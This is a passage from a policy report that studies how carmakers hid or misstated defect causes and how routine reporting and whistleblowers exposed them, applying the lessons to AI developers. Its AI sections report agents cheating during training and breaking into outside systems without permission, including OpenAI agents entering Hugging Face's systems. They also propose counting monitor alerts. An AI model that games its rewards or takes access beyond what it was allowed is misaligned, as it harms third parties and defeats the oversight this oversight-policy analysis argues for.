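| Volkswagen | $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion in civil penalties | Up to $14.7 billion for a first group of US settlements | Several, two of whom went to prison |

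The recall figure for Toyota comes from IndustryWeek's *Toyota Pays $1.2 Billion for 'Sticky Pedal' Cover-Up* (2014). Toyota would have had to pay much of the recall sum even if it had been honest, so only part of it is a cost of concealment.

Toyota's 2007 email allows a rough calculation. Suppose withholding its test results saved Toyota $100 million. If F is roughly $16 million, the most NHTSA could then fine a company for a related series of violations, honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is at least 100/116, or about 86 percent. If F is the $1.27 billion that Toyota eventually paid to prosecutors and NHTSA, the required chance falls to about 7 percent. This is an illustration, because the 2014 settlement punished what Toyota said in 2009 and 2010, not the 2007 negotiation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor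 Corporation* describes the penalty as the largest of its kind ever imposed on a carmaker, so Toyota could hardly have anticipated it and been deterred. The penalty was also less than three days of Toyota's revenue.

GM's silence is harder to explain as a calculation. By 2012 GM could postpone the recall but not avoid it. If the recall cost $100 million and GM discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, a 20-month delay would have saved about $15 million. But GM risked a penalty of hundreds of millions, and the delay was almost certain to be exposed because NHTSA would ask about the timing as soon as GM announced the recall. GM's safety director and safety lawyer said openly that the timeline would look bad. A company minimizing its expected costs would have reported in May 2012. The delay makes more sense for individuals, each of whom could put off delivering bad news for another month,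 and the news got worse the longer they waited.

Congress has set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, so prosecutors had to charge GM with a scheme to conceal the defect and with wire fraud. The fraud charge relied partly on the company's uncorrected 2005 assurance that the switch was not a safety concern. A company that says nothing may therefore be harder to prosecute than one that says something false.

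The rules also made it hard to blame any individual. According to GM's statement, the company, not any employee, had the duty to report a defect, and no employee had the authority to report one until a committee of three vice presidents had decided that it existed. The settlements left prosecutors free to charge individuals at GM and Toyota, but they charged none. Fifteen GM employees left the company. At Volkswagen, by contrast, prosecutors could identify people who had designed the software or lied to regulators about it. A US court sentenced engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers.

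Another limit is that a penalty can't take more than a company has. Takata went bankrupt within months of pleading guilty, and most of its $1 billion penalty went to carmakers and victims. A very large F therefore matters little to a firm that its own defect is likely to destroy anyway.

### Concealment that stays hidden

People or events outside the companies' control exposed all four: a plaintiffs' lawyer with X-rays, reporters, exploding airbags, and university researchers with a portable exhaust meter. At Hyundai and Kia, it was an engineer from inside. If the lawyer in the Georgia case had accepted an early settlement and never compared two switches, GM might have spent another year looking for its complete root cause. The record leaves out companies that were never caught and those that found a defect and reported it within five days, because nobody writes a criminal statement of facts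 about them. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often carmakers conceal a cause, or how often they get away with it.

The record also overrepresents companies that hid causes they knew. Prosecutors need to prove knowledge, so they choose companies whose emails show it. A carmaker that never worked out why its cars crashed would appear in the record as a late recall, or not at all. Companies probably fail to learn causes much more often than these four cases suggest.

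Companies also negotiate the admissions in these settlements with other lawsuits in mind, so the admissions are not neutral history. GM went through bankruptcy in 2009, and a footnote to its admissions states that the new company is not responsible for what the old one knew. Prosecutors charged the new company only with conduct from the spring of 2012 on. The evidence for that date is good, because it matches the salvage-yard tests. But the date was also convenient for drafting a settlement, because it neatly separates not understanding from knowing and falls after the bankruptcy.

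Even with those reservations, the cases show that somebody at each company knew an important truth the company was withholding, so there was concealment that penalties for lying could deter. At GM, though, the concealment came after about ten years in which a penalty for lying about the airbags would have achieved almost nothing, because the people responsible for handling the stalls believed what they were saying. Those years are a reason to impose a duty to investigate.

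### What carries over to AI developers

GM's problem with labels could easily arise at an AI company. Staff who label an agent's shortcuts "quirks" will ask whether a fix is worth the delay, as GM's engineers did about the stalls. OpenAI says its leaders restarted their tests in July 2026 without knowing what on-call staff had seen in late June. If so, this was a small case of organizational concealment, lasting about ten days compared with ten years at GM.

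Just as GM changed a part but kept its old number, an AI developer can retrain a model, or add a filter around it, and go on selling it under the same name. Customers then can't tell which version misbehaved, and later investigators may compare two systems that they wrongly believe to be the same. Waiting for a complete explanation is a bigger danger in AI than it was at GM. GM was missing one fact, that a switch had been changed, but nobody may ever be able to say exactly why a large model did what it did, so a company could use the need for certainty as an excuse to wait indefinitely.

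Other features of the car cases do not carry over to AI. NHTSA chose the eight Toyota models for the 2009 recall mainly from complaints it had collected itself, and it received more than 400,000 complaints about all makes between 2000 and 2010. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable numbers, and two users of the same model may be running it with different instructions and tools, which makes it harder to tell whether they have seen the same failure. Car investigators could also examine physical parts. GM's engineers could visit a junkyard, and the Georgia lawyer could X-ray the switches and needed nothing from GM except testimony. A developer that has not released a model's weights holds the only copy and can retire the model.

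However, an investigator with access to a saved model can run it a thousand times in the same situation, which no one can do with a wrecked Cobalt. A developer can also replace a faulty model on its own servers without waiting for parts, so it has less excuse than GM for a slow repair. This makes the repair cheaper but does not reduce the cost of lawsuits over earlier harm.

The largest difference between carmakers and AI developers may be legal. Prosecutors could charge GM with concealing a defect because the law already required the company to report safety defects by a deadline, and defined what safety meant. Where an AI developer has no such duty, it can legally stay silent about a known training fault as long as it says nothing false.

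## Can routine data reports expose a cause the company does not state?

US carmakers must report the safety defects they find. Every quarter, they must also send NHTSA counts and copies of the claims, complaints and technical reports they have received, whether or not they think anything is wrong. Congress created this early warning reporting (EWR) so that NHTSA could spot a defect before the carmaker admitted to it. If EWR works, a similar duty for AI developers could make their false explanations more likely to come to light, without anyone first having to prove bad faith.

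### From Firestone to the TREAD Act

In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tires began to peel off at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tires in August 2000. *Fiat Chrysler Slapped with $70 Million Fine*, a Reuters story carried by Fox Business, puts the death toll at more than 270, while the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Audit of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2004) puts it at more than 400.

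Several organizations already had some of the evidence. Firestone had its customers' injury and damage claims, and Ford had begun replacing tires on Explorers in Saudi Arabia in 1999. An analyst at the insurer State Farm had sent NHTSA a list of tread failures in 1998. According to the Inspector General, a primary finding of Senate hearings in September 2000 was that NHTSA had not used the data it had to spot the trend.

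When Ford's engineers sorted Firestone's claims by factory, tires from the Decatur, Illinois, plant stood out. This narrowed the search for a cause, but Firestone still blamed the Explorer's handling and the low tire pressure that Ford recommended, while Ford blamed the tires.

Congress responded that autumn with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. NHTSA wrote the reporting details into a federal rule, 49 CFR Part 579, in 2002.

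### What carmakers send

Any company that makes, imports or sells at least 5,000 light vehicles a year in the United States has to report in full. The threshold is 500 for emergency vehicles and 100 for buses, and every maker of child seats has to report. Smaller vehicle makers and most parts suppliers report only claims and notices of deaths. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) sets out the schedule for large carmakers, whose reports cover the current model year and the nine before it. The last row of the table shows the separate duty, under Part 573 of the same regulations, to report a known defect.

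| What the carmaker sends | Form | When |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury claims and notices | One entry per incident | Quarterly |
| Property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims, field reports | Counts, by vehicle component | Quarterly |
| Field reports from sources other than dealers | Copies | Quarterly |
| Bulletins and other messages to dealers or owners about defects | Copies | Monthly |
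| Recalls abroad of similar vehicles | Notice | Within five days |
| A safety defect the company has determined to exist | A description of the defect, the events leading to the decision, and the remedy | Within five working days |

A field report is a written account of a failure from someone such as a company engineer, dealer or fleet operator. It counts under the rule "regardless of whether verified or assessed to be lacking in merit," according to the Center for Auto Safety's copy of *49 CFR Part 579*. A claim counts even if the company has refused to pay it. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, says NHTSA's lawyers confirmed in 2003 that a carmaker must report what a complaint alleges even when the company's own analysis contradicts it.

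A carmaker can therefore send in 500 complaints about stalling without admitting that its cars stall. In the honesty condition, EWR is meant to raise p, the chance that the true cause comes out, while adding little to H, what the company loses by reporting honestly. Part 573, by contrast, requires the company to state that its product is defective, but only once the company has reached that conclusion. GM closed its 2005 inquiry into the ignition switch without concluding that its cars were defective, so it filed no defect report, but it still had to send in the complaints.

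The rule leaves out much of what a company's own engineers conclude. It excludes documents covered by attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, so GM could probably have left out the analysis it commissioned for the Georgia lawsuit. In 2001 NHTSA considered asking for information about internal investigations. Carmakers replied that nobody could say exactly when an investigation begins, and that a duty to report one would have a "chilling effect," meaning it would give companies a reason not to investigate. NHTSA dropped the idea.

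The public sees even less. In 2003 NHTSA decided to release claims of death, injury and property damage, along with production figures for light vehicles, but to withhold warranty claims, complaints and field reports until it opened an investigation. One of its reasons was that field staff might write less candidly if outsiders could read their reports.

### A crime with a 30-day exit

The TREAD Act also made it a crime to falsify or withhold required information with the specific intention of misleading the government about a defect that has caused death or serious injury. U.S. Code's *§ 30170. Criminal Penalties* sets a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Prosecutors can bring a case under this section only if the Secretary of Transportation requests it.

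The section's safe harbor protects a person who did not know, when making the false report, that it would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury, and who corrects it within a reasonable time. The implementing rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a reasonable time as 30 days after the original report. The person must sign a document identifying each improper report, and either supply the missing information or explain why they cannot.

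People who make an honest mistake don't need the safe harbor, because the crime requires intent. It protects only the narrow group who set out to mislead NHTSA and then corrected the report within a month. The deadline runs from the date of the report regardless of later changes at the company, so an executive who joins in the third month and wants to correct a predecessor's lie can't bring that predecessor within the safe harbor. Arguably, the rule gives people a reason to correct a false report during the first month, when they are least likely to have changed their minds.

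### Whether anyone read the reports

By 2004 NHTSA had a database for the new reports, called ARTEMIS, which had taken 42 months to complete instead of the planned 21. It could direct analysts to every reported death, but it couldn't alert them when complaints and warranty claims about the same vehicle's steering were both rising, although finding patterns like that was a main reason for having it. NHTSA had eight analysts to review what the Inspector General expected to be several terabytes of data.

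Eleven years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found deeper problems, described in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Carmakers sorted failures into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. They could file a fault in an airbag part inside a seat under airbags, seats or electrical system. When carmakers asked which category to use, NHTSA let them decide. Some avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead.

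NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it to check compliance. The head of its defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system." Its requests for the documents behind carmakers' figures fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. One large maker of recreational vehicles sent no reports of deaths or injuries for about ten years. NHTSA noticed this in 2004 but took no action until 2014.

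NHTSA also had not worked out what its statistical tests would show if no vehicle had a defect, so it couldn't tell a real trend from chance. Staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no background in statistics. One test that was supposed to be repeatable gave different results when rerun on the same data in the same order.

NHTSA later reorganized the office and increased the staff of its investigative and supporting divisions from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Even so, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), another Inspector General audit, found that 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed their deadlines, as had seven of eight from 2021. NHTSA aims to finish the first stage of an investigation within 120 days, but that stage took 617 days on average in the 2018 and 2019 sample. The number of new investigations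 stayed nearly flat as the staff grew, but that number understates NHTSA's work, because carmakers often recall vehicles after talking to the agency and before it opens a formal case. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019.

### The cause was in the file

GM's ignition switch case is the best test of whether routine data can expose a cause, because GM filed reports throughout the years when its own investigators could not explain the airbag failures. From 2003 to 2013, it submitted about 15,600 field reports and about 2,000 death and injury reports on the vehicles it later recalled.

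Some of these reports described the fault exactly. In March 2005, a GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway after the employee's knee hit the key holder, and concluded that a light knock to the key could shut off the engine. GM filed the report under the code "Engine and Engine Cooling." It filed a similar report about a Pontiac under "Electrical," and a bulletin about the key turning by accident under "Steering." An analyst counting reports under any one code would have seen only part of the pattern.

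GM coded the fatal Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed components. When NHTSA asked for the underlying documents, GM sent the police report that named both the switch and the airbags. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file in 2007, and neither recorded the connection. One of them noticed that the car's data recorder showed the ignition in the accessory position, but attributed the airbag failure to the long delay between the first and last impacts.

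In November 2007, an NHTSA panel considered investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. NHTSA's airbag investigator argued against it because the two cars drew complaints at a rate similar to comparable models. The panel declined, and the employee assigned to keep watching the issue left in 2008 and was not replaced. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones. Those rankings were a warning, but they did not show why the airbags failed.

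In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Before the recall, NHTSA staff read one of the 13 later airbag reports that the auditors thought might involve the switch.

Routine reporting therefore gave the government the cause about seven years before GM announced it. The cause was in the documents, and the counts and codes were nearly useless for finding it. A regulator with trained readers might well have opened an investigation in 2007. The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have, so the episode is mainly evidence about how well the regulator read the reports. It can't show how a carmaker would behave if it expected a careful reading.

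### Eleven years of missing claims

Honda failed to report 1,729 claims and notices of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015). In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the case, Honda gave three reasons: its staff had not entered the date on which some claims arrived, its software had coding problems, and it had read the word "notice" too narrowly. Honda had also failed to report several kinds of warranty claim. It paid $35 million for each set of violations, the most that Congress then allowed for a related series.

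The first penalty was about $20,000 for each missing claim. NHTSA also made Honda commission and publish two outside audits of its reporting, and barred the company from claiming privilege over them. Honda also had to identify any unreported incident that might involve a ruptured Takata airbag inflator. So the gaps in the data covered a period when regulators badly needed a full count of inflator failures.

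The Inspector General found that in late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees asked a carmaker about inconsistencies in its airbag reports. The audit doesn't name the company, but the details match Honda's. The company never fully explained the inconsistencies, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until October 2014, when the company itself disclosed that it had left information out of its reports.

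NHTSA was quicker with Fiat Chrysler. It told the company in July 2015 that its figures were inconsistent, and in September the company confirmed that it had significantly under-reported deaths, injuries and other data, according to Automotive Fleet's *FCA Fined $70M for Regulatory Reporting Lapses*. NHTSA's *Amendment to July 24, 2015 Consent Order* (2015) traces the failures back to 2003. Fiat Chrysler's software had not recognized some reportable information, and nobody had updated it to include the company's new brands. The penalty was $70 million. Ferrari, the motorcycle maker Triumph and two makers of specialty vehicles also paid penalties for EWR failures around this time.

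Neither the Honda nor the Fiat Chrysler settlement alleges that anyone left out claims on purpose, and bad software is a believable explanation. But even an honest company's unaudited data can err in its favor, because a software error that doubled the number of reported deaths would probably alarm executives within a quarter, while one that omitted deaths could go unnoticed for a decade unless someone outside the company checked.

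### A better early warning system, and the case against it

In its 2023 report to Congress, NHTSA largely accepted the lesson of the GM case. It judged copies of field reports, individual death, injury and damage claims, foreign recalls and bulletins to be the most useful material. Bare counts of complaints and field reports were the least useful and also burdensome to produce. It proposed 24 changes, including these:

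- Carmakers would report individual property damage claims and send in dealers' field reports, with a vehicle identification number for each incident. NHTSA could then sort failures by engine or assembly plant.
- Most incident reports would arrive monthly instead of quarterly, and would cover 15 model years instead of ten.
- A company withholding a privileged field report would have to supply a summary that was not privileged.
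- Every two months, certain companies would list the possible safety problems they were evaluating internally.

The list of internal evaluations would revive an idea that NHTSA dropped in 2001. NHTSA said that without that idea, even the improved system would use less than 10 percent of the data available to carmakers on incidents that hadn't led to a claim of death, injury or damage.

Auto Innovators objected that NHTSA had not weighed the burden of any of this against its usefulness. The association's members had reported about 45,000 property damage claims from 2018 to 2022, roughly as many as all the death and injury reports in the same years. These claims can be as trivial as an oil leak that stains a driveway. The association also objected to having to keep updating old entries. Under the existing rule, carmakers don't have to tell NHTSA if a person they reported as injured later dies.

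The association objected most to the list of internal evaluations. NHTSA had used such lists only in settlements with Hyundai, Kia and Daimler's truck business, where it could agree on a definition with each company. The proposed form had 21 fields, including one for the root cause. The association argued that nobody knows the root cause at the start of an investigation, and that engineers would have to update forms when they should be looking for it.

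That argument works well against requiring a company to state the root cause on the first day, but less well against requiring a list of investigations, each with a title, an opening date and a closing reason. NHTSA would have learned from such a list in 2005 that GM had studied stalling Cobalts and stopped because no repair made business sense. The older worry about a chilling effect is harder to dismiss, because a company that has to list its "safety evaluations" may conduct fewer of them or call them something else. GM described its stalls as a matter of customer convenience even without such a requirement.

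### Crash reports from automated vehicles

EWR is slow and sorts failures by component, which suits worn parts better than software. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report individual crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced driver-assistance systems. A crash counted if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver had grabbed the wheel at the last moment. The first report was due within one day for the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit, a pedestrian or an inflated airbag.

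None of these triggers, such as an airbag inflating, depends on what the company believes about the cause. But the order also requires a written narrative, and the company chooses what to include in it.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the vehicle was towed away, and they must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Investigators lose little from the extra four days if the reports are more complete. Losing the tow-away cases matters more, because minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

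NHTSA warns against using the published data to rank companies. The figures are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has on the road or how far they travel. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically also learns of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them, so it reports more.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing further serious injuries.

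Cruise filed its report to NHTSA the next day, as the order required. The report described the collision but omitted the dragging. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it, according to an inquiry by a law firm that Cruise hired.

The omission changed the apparent cause. In an account that ended when the car first stopped, the cause was a reckless human driver, but the car's second movement was Cruise's fault. In a recall the following month, the company explained that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so made the car pull over. A reader of the first report would have had no reason to look for that defect in Cruise's other 950 cars.

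Officials learned what had happened from video and from each other. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it footage ending with the first stop. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown officials the full video. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, then asked for the complete recording and received it on October 13. The law firm found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself," that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

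Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company meets its terms. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary. Losing its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in its home city. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

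The mandatory report did not reveal the cause on its own, but it put Cruise's false account on record within a day, and prosecutors could later compare that account with the video. Other agencies were also asking about the crash at the time, so Cruise could not control every account of it. When an AI developer's agent misbehaves inside the company's own test environment, there is usually no victim, police report or second agency involved, and the developer holds the only recording.

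### Routine reports from AI developers

An AI version of EWR could require a developer to report how often its monitors raised an alert, how many runs its staff stopped, and how many times a model gained access to a system it had no permission to use. The developer would also have to submit copies of the incident records, as EWR requires for field reports, but would not have to explain why any of these events happened.

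Routine data reports might narrow down a cause if developers grouped the data by the right variable. When engineers grouped Firestone's claims by factory, one factory stood out. OpenAI found that cheating had risen during the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. A regulator that received counts for each training run might have noticed the rise and asked about the rewards. It could not have seen the rise from a single total for the whole company.

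Quarterly reports would be too slow. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert on June 27, 2026, and its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems two weeks later. A report for the quarter ending June 30 would probably have arrived after the attack. Developers would need to report serious events within days, under a deadline like the one for automated vehicles, and the regulator would need someone able to read each report immediately.

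A harder problem is that nobody has agreed what to divide the counts by. Suppose one developer has 500 alerts in a million agent runs that last ten hours each, and another has 1,000 alerts in ten million runs that last six minutes each. The first developer's alert rate is five times higher per run, but the second's is 20 times higher per hour of operation. Both figures are correct, and each company would publish the one that makes it look better. Anthropic's break-ins were a tiny share of its test runs, but readers could interpret that share better if they knew how many of the runs gave the model any route to the internet.

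The number of alerts also depends on how thoroughly a developer monitors its models. If a company extends its monitors from a tenth of its runs to all of them, its alerts may rise tenfold even though its models behave as before. A regulator that treated the rise as a bad sign would penalize the company for monitoring more. Developers would therefore have to report at least what share of their runs they monitor and what the monitors can detect.

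The categories, like the denominators, are not settled. Without a common definition, one developer may record a loss of control where another would record a failed test run, so nobody could compare the 80-odd losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI with another company's record. Some carmakers reported fires as a "strange odor," even though "fire" is a much clearer category.

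## Do insiders come forward in time?

A regulator that can't interpret a company's figures may still learn the cause from somebody who works there. An employee can hand over an internal analysis and say which department wrote it and which managers read it. Insiders raise p, the chance of exposure in the honesty condition, only if they come forward, and they must do so early for other companies to avoid the same failure. The best-documented case involves an engineer at Hyundai.

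### An engine fault blamed on a factory

Hyundai and its affiliate Kia both used the Theta II engine, which could fail while the car was moving. Internal parts such as the connecting rods broke, and the car lost power. In the worst cases, the broken parts punctured the engine block and the leaking oil caught fire.

NHTSA asked Hyundai about the problem in June 2015. Hyundai replied that it did not consider this a safety issue, partly because a loud noise or a dashboard light usually warned the driver first. It nevertheless recalled about half a million 2011 and 2012 model-year Sonatas on September 10. According to Hyundai's explanation, which NHTSA quotes in its later settlement with the company, machining at an Alabama factory had left metal debris in the crankshaft, and the debris could block the oil that cooled the bearings. Hyundai added that it had improved its cleaning process in April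 2012, which implied that engines built later were sound.

Kim Gwang-ho had worked at Hyundai since 1991, mostly on engine testing and planning. In 2015 he moved to the Quality Strategy team, which decides on recalls. According to Constantine Cannon, the law firm that represented him, the team found that Hyundai had greatly increased the engine's power without strengthening many of its parts to match. The team recommended design changes and a full recall. Hyundai made the design changes but did not carry out the full recall.

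The firm had an interest in that account, but Kim had given a similar one years before he won any money. Jin (2017) reported for Reuters in *Blowing the whistle in South Korea* that Kim cited an internal report and argued that the fault lay in the engine's design as well as its manufacture, and that it affected more models. Hyundai denied this and had obtained a court injunction that kept Reuters from reading the internal report.

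If Kim was right, debris was at most part of the cause. Blaming debris alone had the same appeal as blaming the open connection in the clinic case, because it implied a smaller repair. A design fault would have obliged Hyundai to fix the engines in all the affected cars.

### What happened to Kim

Kim raised his concerns inside Hyundai, but others there rebuffed him, according to NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination*. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other alleged faults. He later shared his concerns with South Korean regulators and journalists.

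Hyundai fired Kim that November, alleging that he had leaked trade secrets to the media. A South Korean government body ruled in his favor under the country's whistleblower law, and Hyundai took him back while disputing the ruling. In February 2017 police investigating a complaint from Hyundai searched his home and took documents and a hard disk. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, according to Constantine Cannon, but Kim could not find another job.

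On March 31, 2017, Hyundai recalled more Sonatas and some Santa Fe Sports from the 2013 and 2014 model years, again blaming factory debris. That was hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that it had improved the cleaning in April 2012, but a regulator can notice such a discrepancy much more easily if it already has the company's internal documents.

NHTSA opened investigations of Hyundai and Kia that May and settled with them on November 23, 2020. The penalties totaled $210 million, of which the companies paid $81 million in cash and agreed to spend $56 million on safety measures. They would owe the other $73 million only if they broke the terms. Hyundai disagreed with NHTSA's assertions that its recalls had been late and its reports inaccurate. In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim $24.3 million.

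NHTSA wrote in its award order that Kim's information concerned Hyundai's "misrepresentations of the causes and scope" of the defects. The order does not state the true cause. Kim's evidence helped the government penalize Hyundai for its explanation, but an engineer at another carmaker would have learned more about what was wrong with the engine from Kim's interviews than from the order.

### A quick report and a slow penalty

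| Date | Event | Months after the first recall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Hyundai blames factory debris | 0 |
| August 2016 | Kim goes to NHTSA | 11 |
| March 2017 | Hyundai recalls more models | 18 |
| May 2017 | NHTSA opens its investigations | 20 |
| November 2020 | Hyundai and Kia settle | 62 |
| November 2021 | NHTSA announces Kim's award | 74 |

The date Kim first understood the fault is not public. He joined the recall team in 2015, so he could have known about it from that job for at most about 20 months before reporting it. NHTSA took another 51 months to reach a penalty. The full delay was just over five years, mostly after Kim's report, and was close to the one that weakened the threat of exposure in the earlier example.

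Kim's disclosures may have helped drivers sooner. Hyundai's second recall came seven months after his visit, although NHTSA declined to say whether he had prompted it. A South Korean transport official told Jin that Kim's disclosures had led Hyundai to investigate and recall cars there. Constantine Cannon overstates Kim's role in crediting him with forcing the recall of more than 1.6 million vehicles, because NHTSA's figure of 1.6 million includes the Sonatas that Hyundai had recalled 11 months before Kim reached Washington.

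One case of an insider speaking up doesn't show how often insiders do so. Some GM staff understood the ignition switch defect for about 20 months before the company reported it. Federal law offered no reward to vehicle whistleblowers at the time.

### The 2015 reward law

Senators introduced the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act on November 20, 2014, the day of a hearing on Takata's airbags, and it became law on December 4, 2015. Kim made his trip eight months later. In 2021 he told Reuters that the compensation he expected "outweighed the sacrifice I had to make in South Korea" (*Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up*). In 2017 he had given a different reason, that the problems would stay buried without him. He may have had both motives, which the law allowed.

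The main terms are these:

- **Who qualifies.** Current and former employees and contractors of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships, including foreigners. Directors and compliance staff can qualify too, but car owners and trade association staff can't.
- **What they must provide.** Original information, given voluntarily, about a defect or a breach of the safety or reporting rules that is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.
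- **What they can receive.** Between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The $1 million is a threshold, not a deduction, so Kim received 30 percent of the whole $81 million.
- **Confidentiality.** NHTSA may not release information that could reasonably reveal who the whistleblower is, with exceptions such as public legal proceedings and written consent. Insiders can report anonymously through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves to claim an award.

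NHTSA decides whether to pay a whistleblower anything, and the way it settles a case affects the size of the award. Kim also asked for 30 percent of the $56 million in safety spending, which would have brought his award to $41.1 million. NHTSA refused because the government had not collected that money, so he received less than 12 percent of the $210 million reported in headlines. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argued that excluding such spending lets NHTSA manipulate awards. NHTSA replied in its final rule (Federal Register, 2024) that such spending can be an important way to keep a company in compliance.

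Another exclusion, which matters more for hidden causes, covers information an employee learned solely through a communication protected by attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine. If a company has its lawyers oversee its root cause analysis, as FirstEnergy did with its investigations, an employee who knows the cause only from that analysis has nothing eligible to report. An engineer who saw the fault independently can still report it.

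The act gave NHTSA 18 months to write detailed rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025). NHTSA proposed them in April 2023 and adopted them on December 17, 2024, nine years after the act. It then delayed enforcing them until March 20, 2025, so that newly appointed officials could review them, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). NHTSA could pay awards during the wait, and it paid Kim's. But anyone deciding whether to risk a career by reporting had no final rules on what would qualify for an award.

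NHTSA had received more than 150 whistleblower submissions by April 2023, according to its *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2023). NHTSA (2024) put the total at about 300 and expected about 50 a year after that. In March 2026, its *Whistleblower Program* page still listed only Kim's award.

The ratio of one award to roughly 300 submissions understates what insiders contribute. Some submissions probably concerned matters that were not dangerous or that NHTSA already knew about. Others may have led to recalls without a penalty, in which case the whistleblower receives nothing. In some years NHTSA collects no penalty above $1 million, and it expects only one or two qualifying cases a year. An insider who considered these odds would see that a very large payment is possible but very unlikely.

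### Do rewards bring better reports?

There is more evidence from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the US Securities and Exchange Commission did. Among the employees whose names were public, 82 percent said that after speaking up they were fired, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

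Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds studied and 14 percent of those in other industries. A likely reason is the reward offered by the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers. Health companies regularly bill the government, so their employees are often eligible. But a false bill may also be easier for a health worker to recognize than a false explanation is for an engineer.

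In 2014, British financial regulators told Parliament that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of whistleblower reports. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, later provided some evidence, using US appeals court rulings that changed what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The government spent longer investigating the cases, and a larger share ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted baseless claims, that share should have fallen.

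The number of tips alone shows little. The SEC, which also pays 10 to 30 percent of sanctions above $1 million, received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. It awarded $255 million to 47 people that year. Such a program can be very useful to a regulator that has the staff to find the few valuable tips, but NHTSA has no dedicated whistleblower office.

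All of this evidence is about exposing wrongdoing, which differs somewhat from identifying a cause. Someone who finds a false invoice has found the offense itself, but only someone who knows why an engine failed can tell that an account of the failure is false. The results for fraud therefore probably overstate how much rewards would help reveal technical causes.

### False reports and skipped managers

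Companies worry that rewards will encourage staff to invent accusations. Under NHTSA's rule, insiders sign their submissions under penalty of perjury, and anyone who knowingly lies forfeits any award and can face prosecution. Nobody gets paid unless the government wins or settles a case, which also discourages invention. These safeguards work less well against sincere mistakes. An employee who has seen half of the evidence can honestly swear to the wrong cause, so a regulator has to check an insider's explanation as it would the company's.

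Companies also fear that staff who hope for a reward will go straight to the government and leave a problem unfixed that the company could have fixed. Congress partly accepted this concern. If a company has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, insiders generally have to use it to qualify for an award. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe they would face retaliation or the company already knows about the problem, or if they have another good reason.

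While NHTSA was drafting the rule, Hyundai proposed a stricter version that would have required whistleblowers to report internally and then wait a set period before contacting the regulator. NHTSA rejected the waiting period because a company can still address a problem after the regulator learns of it. Kim had already reported internally, so in his case a waiting period would have given Hyundai more time with facts it already had.

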